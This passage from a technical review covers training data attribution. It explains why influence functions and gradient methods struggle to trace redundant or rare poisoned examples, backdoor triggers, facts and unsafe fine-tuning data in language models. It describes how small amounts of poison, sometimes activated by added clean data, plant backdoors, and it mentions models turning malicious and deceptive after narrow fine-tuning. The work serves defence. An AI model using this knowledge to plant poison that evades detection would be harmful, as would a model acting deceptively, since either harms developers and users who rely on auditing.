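The influence function underestimates the effect of removing a single copy by only 10 per cent. The ten copies jointly determine B's parameter, so each has a leverage of 0.10, compared with 0.99 for the lone point. Redundancy has made the estimate much more accurate, but the investigator needs the effect of removing all ten copies, not one. Each copy ranks below all 50 ordinary points, so removing the ten highest-scoring points lowers the prediction by 0.25 and leaves the rare feature's effect intact.

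Adding up the single effects does not help, even when they are exact. To see why, remove $c$ identical copies at once. Their gradients leave a total of $c\,e\,x$, where $e$ is each copy's residual and $x$ its features, and the Hessian falls to $H-c\,xx^\top$. The steps that gave the correction for a single point now give

$$\hat\theta_{-S}-\hat\theta=-\frac{c\,H^{-1}x\,e}{1-ch}.$$

The correction for removing all $c$ copies divides by $1-ch$, where $h$ is the leverage of one copy. With ten copies this divisor is 0.001, compared with 0.900 for removing a single copy. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) prove the corresponding result for ordinary linear regression in *Most Influential Subset Selection*: removing all the copies has $c(1-h)/(1-ch)$ times the effect of removing one. The ratio here is about 9,010, whereas adding up the effects of single removals gives a ratio of 10.

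In general, the exact effect of removing a group depends on a table with one row and one column per member. The diagonal holds each member's leverage, and the other entries hold the overlaps between members. An influence function uses none of this table. The leverage correction uses the diagonal but leaves out the overlaps, which for identical copies are as large as the leverages. Including the overlaps requires knowing which examples belong together, which is what the investigator is trying to find out.

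Real poisoned documents are not exact copies of one another. Those used by Souly and colleagues differed in both their ordinary text and their gibberish, and shared only the trigger and the pattern of gibberish following it. Documents only need to train the model toward the same behavior to be redundant, but the regression can't determine how much their gradients overlap in a large network.

### Looking for the group

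One way to allow for interactions between examples is to remove the one with the largest effect, refit the model, score the remaining examples again, and repeat. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt and colleagues, 2024) tested this on linear regressions, where the aim was to find out whether dropping under 1 per cent of the data could reverse the sign of a coefficient. Adding up the exact effects of removing each point alone sometimes missed such a set, because one outlier can mask another. Removing points one at a time and refitting after each removal passed all the paper's tests. Hu and colleagues also found that refitting helped, including in classification tasks and neural networks.

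The procedure would still fail on the ten copies. Each ordinary point with target 1 has a larger effect than any copy until only one copy is left, so the procedure never starts removing copies, and its first ten removals are all ordinary points. Two copies are enough to make it fail, since removing one of them lowers the prediction by just 0.005.

Scores that ignore the size of the residual do better. With renormalized influence, each of the ten copies scores 0.100 and each ordinary point with target 1 scores 0.020. The copies rank first, even though removing any one of them would have almost no effect. Adding more copies lowers their score, but it stays above the ordinary points' score until there are as many copies as ordinary points. These scores still don't estimate the effect of removing one copy or all of them.

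Starting from a model trained without the poison also helps. Koh and colleagues note that influence functions can estimate the effect of adding examples but tend to overestimate it. In the regression with no rare points, the curvature in direction B is only 0.01, so the estimated effect of adding one is 100, but the true effect is 0.990. The estimate is about 100 times too large, yet it still ranks the rare point far ahead of any ordinary one. An investigator could use this method only with a model from before the poisoning, such as an earlier checkpoint if the suspect data came late in training.

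Some defences assume that each poisoned example must have a disproportionately large effect. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026), a defence for models that summarize text, uses influence functions to pick out candidates on this basis. The assumption does not hold in the ten-copy regression, where the planted points have the smallest individual effects in the dataset.

### Representations instead of parameter gradients

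Direct tests on language models have mostly used fine-tuning, where datasets are small enough for researchers to score every example. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 5,000 instruction examples, 250 of which contained a trigger and a response with altered sentiment. The backdoor worked on more than 99 per cent of test prompts containing the trigger. In a second test, 250 of the 5,000 examples were openly harmful. In a third, 100 of 1,000 examples contained a planted factual error, such as the wrong chemical symbol for silver.

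They compared gradient-based methods with their own method, RepT, which uses the model's internal representations, the numbers it computes at each layer while processing text. For each example, RepT takes the representation at the last token of the prompt and adds the gradient of the loss with respect to the representation at the first token of the response. This gradient indicates how the representation would have to change to produce that response. RepT scores each training example by the cosine similarity between its combined vector and the query's.

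The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve for the top of each ranking. The ranges cover the three models and, for factual errors, two different errors. LESS is a gradient method that adjusts for the optimiser, compresses the gradients and compares them by cosine similarity.

| Method | Harmful examples (5%) | Factual errors (10%) | Backdoor (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.09–0.22 | 0.41–0.66 | 0.04–0.06 |
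| TracIn | 0.12–0.26 | 0.54–0.74 | 0.05–0.07 |
| TracIn with layer normalization | 0.33–0.59 | 0.34–0.62 | 0.05–0.08 |
| LESS | 0.59–0.73 | 0.25–0.51 | 0.05–0.11 |
| RepT | 1.00 | 0.93–1.00 | 1.00 |

The gradient methods did about as well on the backdoor as a random order, which would score about 0.05. Rescaling the gradients helped a lot with harmful examples but hardly at all with the backdoor. Li and colleagues suggest that the clean and poisoned examples were too similar. A poisoned example is mostly an ordinary instruction with an ordinary kind of response, so its gradient mostly resembles those of clean examples. They also found that short responses have longer gradients, which biases scores that depend on gradient length.

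RepT was also much faster, taking 0.37 hours to score harmful examples for a 7-billion-parameter model, while influence functions took 20 hours. For a 70-billion-parameter model, 98.5 per cent of RepT's 100 top-ranked examples were harmful, compared with 38 per cent for LESS.

The perfect score on the backdoor is weaker evidence than it looks, because every poisoned example and every query contained the trigger, while the clean examples, which came from an ordinary instruction dataset, did not. A method could therefore succeed just by recognizing that two prompts shared the trigger, and an investigator who already knew the trigger could find the same examples with a text search. A harder test would include harmless examples that also contain the trigger.

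### Choosing which behaviour to measure

A year later, three of the same researchers included such examples in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). They and their co-authors argue that attribution methods often disagree because of specification mismatch, not only because of approximation error. They break the specification into three choices: how to measure the behaviour, how to change the training data, and how the model responds to that change, for example through a single gradient step or full retraining.

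The first experiments varied one choice at a time in a logistic regression on FashionMNIST, a collection of small images of clothing. This model has a single optimum, so the researchers could calculate the quantities accurately and rule out approximation error as the main cause of any disagreement. They then repeated the comparisons with a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The table gives Kendall's $\tau$, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

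| Choice varied | Rankings compared | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Loss on the query; lead over the strongest wrong answer | 0.747 | 0.944 |
| Behaviour | Loss on the query; raw score (logit) of the answer | 0.408 | 0.501 |
| Change to the data | Removing an example; greatly increasing its weight | 0.771 | 0.060 |
| Model's response | One gradient step; five gradient steps | 0.957 | 0.970 |
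| Model's response | One gradient step; inverse-Hessian response | 0.043 | 0.058 |

The last row compares what simple gradient similarity is meant to measure with what influence functions are meant to measure. The two are almost unrelated, so both methods could measure their targets accurately and still flag completely different documents as suspect.

In a second set of comparisons, Li and colleagues kept the specification fixed and measured only approximation error. The rankings got worse as the change to the model grew. This supports the worry that first-order estimates are least reliable for the examples that matter most. However, Li and colleagues enlarged the changes by increasing step sizes and weights, not by choosing rarer examples.

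The backdoor test used Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on 5,000 school science questions with explanations. In 500 poisoned examples, a trigger appeared in one kind of context with a wrong answer, while in another 500 the same triggers appeared in a different context with the right answer. The model learned to distinguish the two contexts. It gave the planted wrong answer to 81 per cent of triggered questions in the first, and its accuracy in the second stayed at about 95 per cent.

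The next table shows the area under the precision-recall curve for finding the 500 poisoned examples. Ranking the examples at random scored 0.105. GradSim compares gradients as TracIn does, but uses only the final model.

| Method | Loss on whole response | Loss on explanation | Logit of the answer | Lead over strongest rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradSim | 0.092 | 0.090 | 0.221 | 0.180 |
| TracIn | 0.481 | 0.104 | 0.872 | 0.782 |
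| TRAK | 0.089 | 0.087 | 0.193 | 0.184 |
| LESS | 0.091 | 0.088 | 0.183 | 0.207 |

Measuring only the answer, rather than the whole response, improved every method, but only TracIn then did well. A poisoned response has the same explanation as a clean one and differs only in the single letter at the end. The loss on the whole response averages over all tokens, so that letter has little effect on it. TracIn's large advantage over GradSim comes from the checkpoints, which suggests that the low-loss penalty also affected the results, though the experiment did not isolate it.

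Representation similarity, which uses no gradients, averaged 0.492 but varied greatly between runs. It selected the harmless triggered examples about twice as often as chance, which supports the suspicion that such methods partly detect the trigger rather than its effect. RepT, which does use a gradient, was not in the comparison. In a related test with wrong answers but no trigger, representation similarity alone scored 0.100, and adding information about both the training loss and the queried behaviour raised the score to 0.984.

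No measure was best for every task. When Li and colleagues planted mismatched explanations instead of wrong answers, GradSim scored 0.596 using the loss on the explanation and 0.242 using the answer's margin over the other options. The backdoor result held for Gemma-2-9B, where switching TracIn from the loss on the response to the answer's logit raised the score from 0.246 to 0.855. The same change raised the score from 0.115 to 0.464 on Llama-3.1-8B, which had learned a weaker backdoor.

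The choice of query affected the scores even more. TracIn reached 0.872 only when the query contained the trigger in the right context and the measured answer was the planted one. If either the trigger or the planted answer was missing, no gradient method scored above 0.31 with any measure. An investigator who has never seen the backdoor in action therefore has no suitable query to trace.

### Evidence of redundancy in the removal test

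For each method, Li and colleagues also removed the 500 top-ranked examples and retrained Qwen3-8B. This measures the effect of removing a group of examples on a language model, which bears directly on redundancy. The table lists some of the results, ordered by how much of the poison each method removed.

| Ranking used | Share of poison removed | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 11% | 80.9% |
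| GradSim, logit of the answer | 22% | 79.5% |
| LESS, lead over strongest rival | 24% | 80.3% |
| TracIn, loss on whole response | 50% | 56.3% |
| TracIn, lead over strongest rival | 75% | 5.1% |
| TracIn, logit of the answer | 84% | 5.3% |
| Known poison | 100% | 5.0% |

Removing about a quarter of the poison had almost no effect on attack success, and removing three-quarters worked as well as removing all of it. Results at 50 per cent varied widely from run to run, as they would near a threshold. Removing the examples ranked highest by LESS, with the loss computed on the whole response, did not fit this pattern. It removed only 11 per cent of the poison but lowered average attack success to 62 per cent, again with wide variation. The methods also removed different examples, so these results do not isolate the effect of the amount of poison removed.

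Because of this pattern, a defender can eliminate the backdoor even with a ranking that misses a sixth of the poisoned documents. But an investigator who removes only a quarter of them and retrains will see no improvement, and may wrongly conclude that those documents were harmless.

### How rare was the poison?

Poison made up 5 per cent of the data in RepT's backdoor test and 10 per cent in the later one, so it was not rare in either. RepT's test used 250 poisoned examples, the same number that Souly and colleagues needed, but among only 4,750 clean ones. In Souly and colleagues' largest model, the poisoned share of the training text was about 30,000 times smaller than in RepT's test. At that scale, even a tiny false-alarm rate is enough for false alarms to far outnumber real finds.

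The lowest dose in the tests described so far is the 10 poisoned sentences among 67,349 that Hammoudeh and Lowd traced with GAS. That was 0.015 per cent of the examples, about a hundred times the poisoned share of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data, and Hammoudeh and Lowd's model was much smaller. A brief search found no test of attribution on a backdoor planted during pretraining at doses like those Souly and colleagues used. The good results with TracIn and RepT show that poison can leave a usable trace in a fine-tuned model, but not that anyone could find the poison in a pretraining corpus.

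### Poison that needs clean data

Redundancy makes each poisoned document's effect depend on the others. The effect can also depend on clean documents. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found poisoned examples that did little on their own but created a backdoor once the researchers added clean data of the same kind.

In their main experiment, Clarke and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue 5,000 number sequences for a user with a particular name. The sequences contained no German. A fresh copy of the model trained on them never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 sequences that the model had written for other users without the instruction. A model trained on the combined set answered the named user in German 72 per cent of the time and everyone else in English. Training on the 5,000 poisoned sequences alone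 for the same number of steps did not have this effect.

This experiment depends on the fact that a model trained on the output of an identical model can pick up traits that the text does not visibly contain. Other experiments did not depend on this effect. Qwen3-8B adopted a nineteenth-century persona in 8.1 per cent of its responses to that user after training on 600 examples that paired the name with obsolete bird names. Adding 20,000 examples with current bird names raised this to 71.9 per cent. In a small digit classifier, 500 mislabelled digits with a white patch made it misread 9.8 per cent of patched digits from other classes. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits without the patch raised the rate to 60.5 per cent, while adding the same number of correctly labelled digits from the other classes lowered it to 6.2 per cent.

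The effect also occurred with a safety technique. Developers sometimes train a model on examples of cheating, paired with a prompt that asks for it, so that the model will not cheat without the prompt. When all 970 training examples were of this kind, 6.7 per cent of the model's answers under that prompt were misaligned, compared with 4.3 per cent before training. When ordinary examples with an ordinary prompt replaced 80 per cent of them, the figure rose to 15.7 per cent, while the rate of misaligned answers under an ordinary prompt hardly changed.

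Clarke and colleagues explain this with a ridge regression much like the one above. One feature represents the task, such as continuing a number sequence, and the other the trigger, such as the name. Let $t$ and $g$ be their coefficients. Each of the $n_p$ poisoned examples has both features and a target of 1, and each of the $n_c$ clean examples has only the task and a target of 0. If the clean task matches the poisoned one exactly, training minimizes

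$$n_p(t+g-1)^2+n_c\,t^2+a\,t^2+c\,g^2,$$

where $a$ and $c$ are the penalties on the two coefficients. The name is a small part of the prompt, so the model would need a large coefficient to use it, and $c$ is much larger than $a$. Setting both derivatives to zero gives

$$g=\frac{1}{1+c/n_p+c/(a+n_c)}.$$

A chat question contains the name but not the task, so $g$ is the strength of the backdoor. With only poisoned data, the penalty favours linking the trait to the task. Clean examples contain the task without the trait, so the model has to link the trait to the name instead. With the illustrative values $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give a backdoor strength of 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples raises it to 0.76.

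This also suggests why Souly and colleagues found that the amount of clean data hardly mattered. A pretraining corpus always contains a vast amount of ordinary text without the trigger, so the last term in the denominator becomes negligible and the strength depends only on the number of poisoned examples. However, the formula is smooth, so it does not explain why the backdoor appeared so suddenly between 100 and 250 documents.

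Differentiating $g$ with respect to the number of poisoned examples gives each one an influence score of $g^2c/n_p^2$. This score is 0.00000006 when the poisoned data stand alone and 0.000035 in the mixture, so the same example becomes more than 500 times as influential because of the data around it. A score calculated on a suspect dataset in isolation can therefore be correct but give no warning of the dataset's effect in the full training run.

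Adding up a fixed score for each example cannot even approximate the backdoor's strength. The poisoned examples alone produce a strength of 0.03 and the clean examples alone produce 0, so the scores would add up to 0.03, but training on both produces 0.76. A datamodel also adds up fixed scores, so it has the same limitation. If it were fitted on random halves of the mixture, every half would contain tens of thousands of clean examples. It could predict well for mixtures like these, but it would badly underestimate the effect of removing all the clean data.

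An influence function calculated for the mixture would rank the examples sensibly, giving each poisoned example about 400 times the score of a clean one. But adding up the clean examples' scores would understate their combined effect. The scores total 0.009, although removing all the clean examples would lower the strength by 0.73. This may not matter to an investigator looking for planted data, since the clean examples are harmless elsewhere and nobody would want to delete them. It matters more to someone who wants to know which change to the data created the problem, because that change could be the addition of a clean dataset.

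Clarke and colleagues did not test any attribution methods, and their language-model experiments covered only fine-tuning of two small models. In the German experiment, the effect disappeared when they replaced the usual optimiser with plain gradient descent, or when the clean data were general instructions instead of number sequences. With 50,000 or more poisoned sequences, one of the models learned the backdoor without any clean data, which the regression does not explain. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising features that identify where data came from before mixing datasets. In the German experiment, deleting the names from every prompt reduced the rate to zero in all nine settings they tried, and did not require identifying any poisoned examples.

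## Rare facts in pretraining text and what they suggest about dangerous instructions

An attacker decides how many poisoned documents to plant, but most rare text gets into a pretraining corpus by accident. A few web pages give someone's birthplace or explain how to make a poison, and a model may learn it from them. Researchers mostly use facts to test whether attribution can trace such knowledge. It is easy to check whether a model knows a fact like "Warsaw is the capital of Poland", because the question has one short answer. Most sentences that state the fact contain both names, so researchers can use a program to find and delete them, then train a second model without them. Facts are also harmless, so researchers can publish the data and the models.

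### Deleting sentences and retraining

Sindlinger and colleagues trained pairs of small language models, one on a full corpus and one on the same corpus without the sentences that had a chosen property. They kept only the queries that the first model got right and the second got wrong, because the deleted sentences probably caused the difference. For each query, they then ranked training sentences by estimated influence and counted how many of the top ten had the property.

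The models used the architecture of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, and had 125 million or 356 million parameters. They were trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens of Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text, except for one pair trained on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The three estimators were GradSim, TrackStar and K-FAC, a slightly simpler version of EK-FAC. All three used compressed gradients rescaled to equal length. The baseline was BM25, a search-engine formula that uses no information about the model and scores a text by the query words it contains, giving more weight to rare words.

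Each query had a wrong version that differed only in the property. Sentences were ranked by their influence on the right version minus their influence on the wrong one. For each of four grammatical patterns, the table gives the percentage of top-ten sentences that had the property, using the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens.

| Pattern | Right and wrong version | Queries | GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC |
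|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifier after "there" | There are few cars / There are all cars | 69 | 77 | 78 | 86 |
| Negative polarity | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 33 | 35 | 45 | 51 |
| Question word with its noun | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 191 | 37 | 15 | 50 |
| Reflexive pronoun | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 354 | 12 | 20 | 30 |

BM25 scored 100 per cent on reflexives, because the two versions differ only in the pronoun and a search for "himself" is enough. It matched K-FAC on question words and did worse on the other two patterns. K-FAC's successes were often word matches too. Of the reflexive sentences in its top ten, 96 per cent contained the same pronoun as the query.

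Some of the apparent errors may come from the labels. Sindlinger and colleagues checked their question-word filter by hand and found that it caught only 62 per cent of the relevant sentences, and that only 62 per cent of the sentences it flagged were relevant. Other misses were sentences with related constructions. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive, but it may still help a model learn which pronoun goes with "boy".

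An investigator will not always have a suitable wrong version for comparison. Ranking by influence on the right version alone gave similar results for quantifiers, question words and facts, but much worse results for reflexives and negative polarity.

### Facts that survive deletion

Sindlinger and colleagues used BEAR, a set of 7,731 facts that each link two names. BEAR tests each fact with three differently worded sentences and a list of possible answers. They counted a fact as learned only if the model ranked the right answer first all three times. They tested only facts whose two names appeared together in at least ten sentences, which left 601 facts for Common Corpus and 3,221 for Wikipedia.

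For every fact the full model had learned, they deleted all sentences containing both names. They also deleted sentences containing only one of the names, unless that name occurred in at least 30,000 sentences, because deleting every mention of France, for example, would have changed the corpus too much. The Wikipedia filter removed 2.3 million sentences, or 1.2 per cent of the total.

The deletions had little effect. Accuracy fell from 20.5 to 17.3 per cent for Wikipedia and from 18.8 to 15.1 per cent for Common Corpus. The model trained on the full Wikipedia data had learned 659 of the facts, and the model trained on the filtered data still answered 398 of them correctly, or 60 per cent.

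Part of the explanation may be that the filter missed some mentions, since names have many variants. But for a less common name, the filter removed every mention it recognised, so a model that still completes the fact must be using a missed variant or a more general pattern, such as people with Polish-looking surnames often being born in Poland.

Some of the changes may also be noise. The filtered Wikipedia model lost 261 facts, but it also got 158 facts right that the full model had got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these gains to weaker competition between answers. With fewer mentions of Warsaw, for instance, the model can become more likely to name Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic. However, they trained each model only once, with the data in a different order, so some facts could have changed in either direction by chance. If some of the 261 losses were due to chance,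 the deleted sentences did not cause them, and a good estimator would not have ranked those sentences highly for those facts.

On the facts that only the full model knew, TrackStar had the best top-ten precision, at 35 per cent for Common Corpus (52 facts) and 26 per cent for Wikipedia (261 facts), with K-FAC close behind. These precisions are far above chance, since a fact may have only ten sentences in a pool of five million. The search was easier than a real one, though, because the pool contained all of each fact's sentences but only one in 39 of Wikipedia's other sentences.

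BM25 did poorly on facts in this comparison, mainly because of the subtraction. Subtracting the score for "Paris is in Germany" from the score for "Paris is in France" cancels the word "Paris" and leaves a search for "France". BM25 improved substantially when the ranking used only the correct version.

### What ranked highly instead

In K-FAC's top tens for the Wikipedia model, 19 per cent of the sentences contained both names and 66 per cent contained only one. A few per cent more stated the same relation for a different answer, such as "capital of" with Germany, or used the relation's words with neither name. About 22 per cent were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", and most of these contained only one name.

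Sindlinger and colleagues blame the fragments on rescaling. A sentence's gradient is the sum of the gradients from its tokens. Suppose that every token contributes a gradient of the same length, that these all point in unrelated directions, and that only one of them matches the query. The cosine similarity for a sentence of $n$ tokens is then

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n},$$

which is 0.5 for a fragment of four tokens and 0.2 for a sentence of 25, about the average length in the Wikipedia data. Before rescaling, the two would have scored the same. Rescaling therefore gives an advantage to short text that mentions the right name and says nothing about it.

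The single-name sentences are harder to judge. They count as misses in the precision figures, but the filter deleted some of them, which may have helped erase the fact. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to train one model with only the two-name sentences deleted and another with only the single-name sentences deleted.

The study used one architecture, small models and a single training run for each dataset. Its facts were rare by most standards, since ten sentences make up about one 20-millionth of the Wikipedia data, but it excluded facts that a corpus states only once or twice. It also did not report whether precision was worse for facts with ten sentences than for those with thousands.

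### Stating a fact and causing a model to know it

Two other studies, summarized by Sindlinger and colleagues, also found that influence rankings often miss the text that states a fact. In 2022, Akyürek and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on facts it did not already know, and BM25 found the relevant examples better than TracIn did. In 2025, Ruis and colleagues applied EK-FAC to models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters and a sample of pretraining text. The 500 top-ranked documents included ones supporting the fact in only 30 to 55 per cent of cases.

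*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* compared the methods on 5,415 facts and a model with 8 billion parameters. In one test, the researchers searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, of which an average of 2.5 stated any given fact. BM25 was better at finding passages that stated the fact, while TrackStar was better at finding passages that changed the model. To measure that change, the researchers trained the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage and recorded how much the probability of the right answer rose. This measurement suits TrackStar, whose formula approximates the effect of such a step. The measurement does not show what would have happened if the passage had never been in the corpus.

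The same study found that results depend heavily on how many sentences are searched. Earlier tests, including Akyürek and colleagues', mixed the correct sentences with only 300 others per query. In that setting, the researchers' version of TRAK had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.401. This score averages one divided by the rank of the first correct sentence, so it is 1 if a correct sentence always comes first and 0.5 if one always comes second. With all 19.6 million sentences, TRAK's score fell to 0.001. Most of the fall came from the output TRAK measures, the way it corrects gradients, and its lack of rescaling, so other gradient methods need not do as badly. But a good result among a few hundred sentences doesn't show that a method will work on a whole corpus.

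Retraining gives some evidence that text can influence a model's recall of a fact without stating it. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, a benchmark for attribution in language models, repeated the test with Akyürek and colleagues' data and three newer models. BM25 put 78 to 87 per cent of the supporting examples in its top 50, while the best gradient method for each model managed 17 to 26 per cent. They then removed each method's ten top-ranked examples and retrained the models, which still gave 36 to 49 per cent of the facts correctly after removals based on BM25, but 29 to 37 per cent after removals based on LESS. On the largest model, removing LESS's choices reduced accuracy the most, although LESS had found less than 4 per cent of the supporting examples in its top 50.

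Jiao and colleagues also built a test in which matching words helps less. They fine-tuned models on short factual statements after consistently replacing some of the answers, for example "Italy" with "Canada". One training example gave Canada as the origin of an Italian cheese, and the fine-tuned model gave Canada as the place where an Italian businessman had died. The task was to trace that false answer to the training examples with the same replacement. On Llama-3.1-8B, cosine similarity between gradients ranked 63 per cent of those examples in the top 50, compared with 31 per cent for BM25. After the researchers removed the ten highest-ranked examples for each replaced answer and retrained, the model repeated its false answers 1 per cent of the time with the gradient ranking and 27 per cent with BM25.

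The gap was smaller for the two smaller models. Jiao and colleagues also chose queries that the original model had answered falsely in all five runs, so some of the decline would probably have happened after any retraining. They did not report a control in which they removed random examples. The models learned each replacement from about 60 examples on average, so the test also provides little evidence about a fact that appears once.

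These results suggest that a high-ranking document is sometimes a real cause of the model's answer even if it does not state the fact. A model can learn what to guess from sentences about other people with similar names, and removing those sentences could change the answer more than removing one of several statements of the fact. The verbless fragments are more likely to be errors, since their advantage comes from a known side effect of rescaling. Only a removal experiment can show whether a particular document affected the answer.

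Gradients and word matching also disagree more generally. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared twelve attribution methods on five tasks and seven fine-tuned models. Methods that used the same kind of information agreed moderately, but agreement between methods that used different kinds, such as gradients and shared words, was low and depended on the task. An investigator may therefore need one method to find the page that contains a fact and another to find out why the model can state it.

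### Averaging over categories

One response to unreliable scores for single documents is to average them. In *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) used TrackStar to study which parts of a corpus support different abilities of OLMo3-7B, a language model with public training data. They judged the scores of individual documents too noisy to show this, so they sorted documents into 576 categories (24 topics by 24 formats) and calculated each category's average influence on four sets of test questions.

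On average, the model drew on literature and customer-support text for questions about social situations, and mainly on documentation for questions about science and factual knowledge. To check this, the researchers trained the model to forget high-scoring documents and compared the damage with forgetting random documents on the same topic. Forgetting the high-scoring documents did clearly more damage on the social questions and somewhat more on one of the knowledge tests. There was no significant difference on another knowledge test, and on science reasoning, forgetting the high-scoring documents did slightly less damage than forgetting random ones. A later abstract on the website of MATS, a research training programme that supported the work, reports that the targeted damage also appeared in two other models, although the influential categories differed.

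Averaging works for an ability that a model learns from millions of documents, but it can hide one learned from only a few. Matlin and colleagues sampled up to 10,000 documents for each category, and in a full sample each document's score makes up one ten-thousandth of the average. If the scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the standard error of the average is $\sigma/\sqrt{10{,}000}=\sigma/100$. One document would have to score 100 standard deviations above the rest to raise the average by a single standard error.

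The document would probably not be in the sample, which contained 5.7 million of the corpus's 1.26 billion distinct documents, or about one in 220. At that rate, about one of 250 planted documents would be included in the analysis. The categories also left out Wikipedia, a likely source of technical knowledge. Listing each category's highest-scoring documents next to its average would keep rare documents visible, but it would rely on individual scores, which the researchers did not trust.

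### Tracing unsafe examples

Few attribution tests use dangerous text, and the closest ones involve fine-tuning. In another part of DATE-LM, Jiao and colleagues mixed 66 to 97 unsafe examples with 10,000 ordinary conversations and fine-tuned three models on them. The unsafe examples came from three collections of harmful requests with harmful answers, such as advice on spreading genocide denial. The researchers used 10 to 30 other examples from the same collection as queries and averaged each training example's scores over them.

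A second version added 66 to 121 safe lookalikes, which are examples where a similar request was refused. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over the three collections. A random order would score about 0.01. The attribution scores are for Llama-3.1-8B. Wildguard and Llama Guard are language models trained to recognise harmful text, so they classify the text of the examples and don't estimate influence.

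| Method | Without lookalikes | With lookalikes |
|---|---|---|
| Representation similarity | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Gradient cosine similarity | 0.567 | 0.442 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.371 | 0.234 |
| Wildguard | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Llama Guard | 0.782 | 0.766 |

EK-FAC needed too much memory to run on this model. On a model with 1 billion parameters, it fell from 0.609 to 0.334. The lookalikes barely affected the two classifiers, but every attribution method ranked them highly.

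The methods were probably responding to the subject and style that the refusals share with the unsafe examples. Indirect influence is a good explanation for the sentences with one name but not for the refusals, because training on a refusal should make a harmful answer less likely. An accurate estimate would therefore give a refusal a low or negative score.

The choice of query made an even larger difference. In the main test, each query used the harmful answer from the dataset. When Jiao and colleagues used harmful answers that the model itself had written, LESS fell from 0.724 to 0.006 on one collection and from 1.000 to 0.002 on another, no better than a random order. They suggest that the model's answers produce noisy gradients. This check covered only their weakest model, Pythia-1B, but the result is worrying because investigators usually start from the model's own answer.

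The researchers also removed the 30 highest-ranked examples from data without lookalikes and retrained. For one collection, Llama-3.1-8B then gave fully harmful answers to 72 per cent of test requests when LESS had chosen the examples to remove, and to 86 per cent when Wildguard had. The results look noisy, however, because on another collection the model retrained after LESS's removals was harmful 23 per cent of the time, less than a model trained on no unsafe examples (32 per cent).

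DATE-LM does not isolate rare dangerous instructions. Its unsafe examples made up nearly 1 per cent of the data and covered many subjects, and all showed an assistant complying with a harmful request. The models may already have learned how to do the harmful things in pretraining. A brief search found no study that removes a few dangerous instructions from a pretraining corpus, or adds them to it, and then tries to trace the resulting knowledge, though one may exist. *DataDignity*, by Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, presents a related benchmark that tests whether a method can find the article that best supports an answer. It uses 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles, which are not about hazards and share few words with the questions.

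### From facts to instructions

Deleting the obvious source of a fact may not remove the knowledge, and of the findings about facts, this one probably transfers best to dangerous instructions. Six in ten facts survived the deletion of nearly every sentence that stated them. Instructions for making a toxin combine many facts with general laboratory methods, and harmless textbooks contain most of both. A model trained without the one page that has the full recipe could therefore still reconstruct much of it. An influence ranking full of ordinary chemistry might then be correct, but of little use to someone who wants a page to delete.

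A recipe may instead depend on one unusual step that appears on only one page. A model can't infer an arbitrary step the way it can infer a birthplace from a surname, so removing that page could have a large effect, which should in principle make the page easier to trace. The fact experiments can't confirm this because they excluded facts with fewer than ten supporting sentences. Tracing could also be hard because a page the model has memorized may have a very small gradient.

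The answer to a fact question is also only a few tokens long, while a set of instructions may run to hundreds, most of them ordinary words and formatting. The backdoor experiments showed that such tokens can easily outweigh the single one that matters. An investigator could use only the unusual step as the query, if an expert can identify it. Long source texts cause the same problem. Under the assumptions used above for short sentences, one matching token in a 2,000-token web page gives a cosine similarity of about 0.02. Scoring the page in short passages would raise the similarity, but it would also bring back the fragments.

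Word search is the obvious first step for dangerous instructions, as it was for facts, because chemical names and other technical terms are distinctive and the search takes little enough compute to run on a whole corpus. But it fails if the source uses different words or another language, and gradients may help there. Anthropic translated the query from the shutdown case into Korean and Turkish and measured how much the ten top-ranked English passages influenced the translations. A search for the Korean words would have found none of those passages, yet their influence on the translations was considerably stronger in larger models.

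Dangerous subjects also have more lookalikes than most facts do. News reports, safety data sheets, court records and refusals all use the same terms as a recipe without giving the method. DATE-LM's scores fell sharply when about a hundred of 10,000 examples were lookalikes, and a web corpus could contain many thousands of lookalikes for every page with working instructions.

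## Harmless-looking fine-tuning data that make a model less safe

Some training data make a model less safe without containing anything a reader would object to. In 2024, Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning a chat model on popular, harmless instruction datasets can weaken its safeguards. An investigator can recognise a recipe by reading the candidate documents, but reading these datasets doesn't reveal which examples are responsible. The examples' gradients might show which ones are.

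Emergent misalignment is the best-known case of narrow training with broad effects. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to answer programming requests with insecure code that the requests had not asked for. The models then gave malicious advice and acted deceptively on subjects other than programming. Models trained on secure code did not, and neither did models trained on insecure code requested for a harmless educational purpose. Wang and colleagues later found internal features resembling a "misaligned persona" whose activity predicts and controls the effect. This suggests that the training strengthens a general persona rather than teaching only a bad coding habit.

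### Gradients of insecure code

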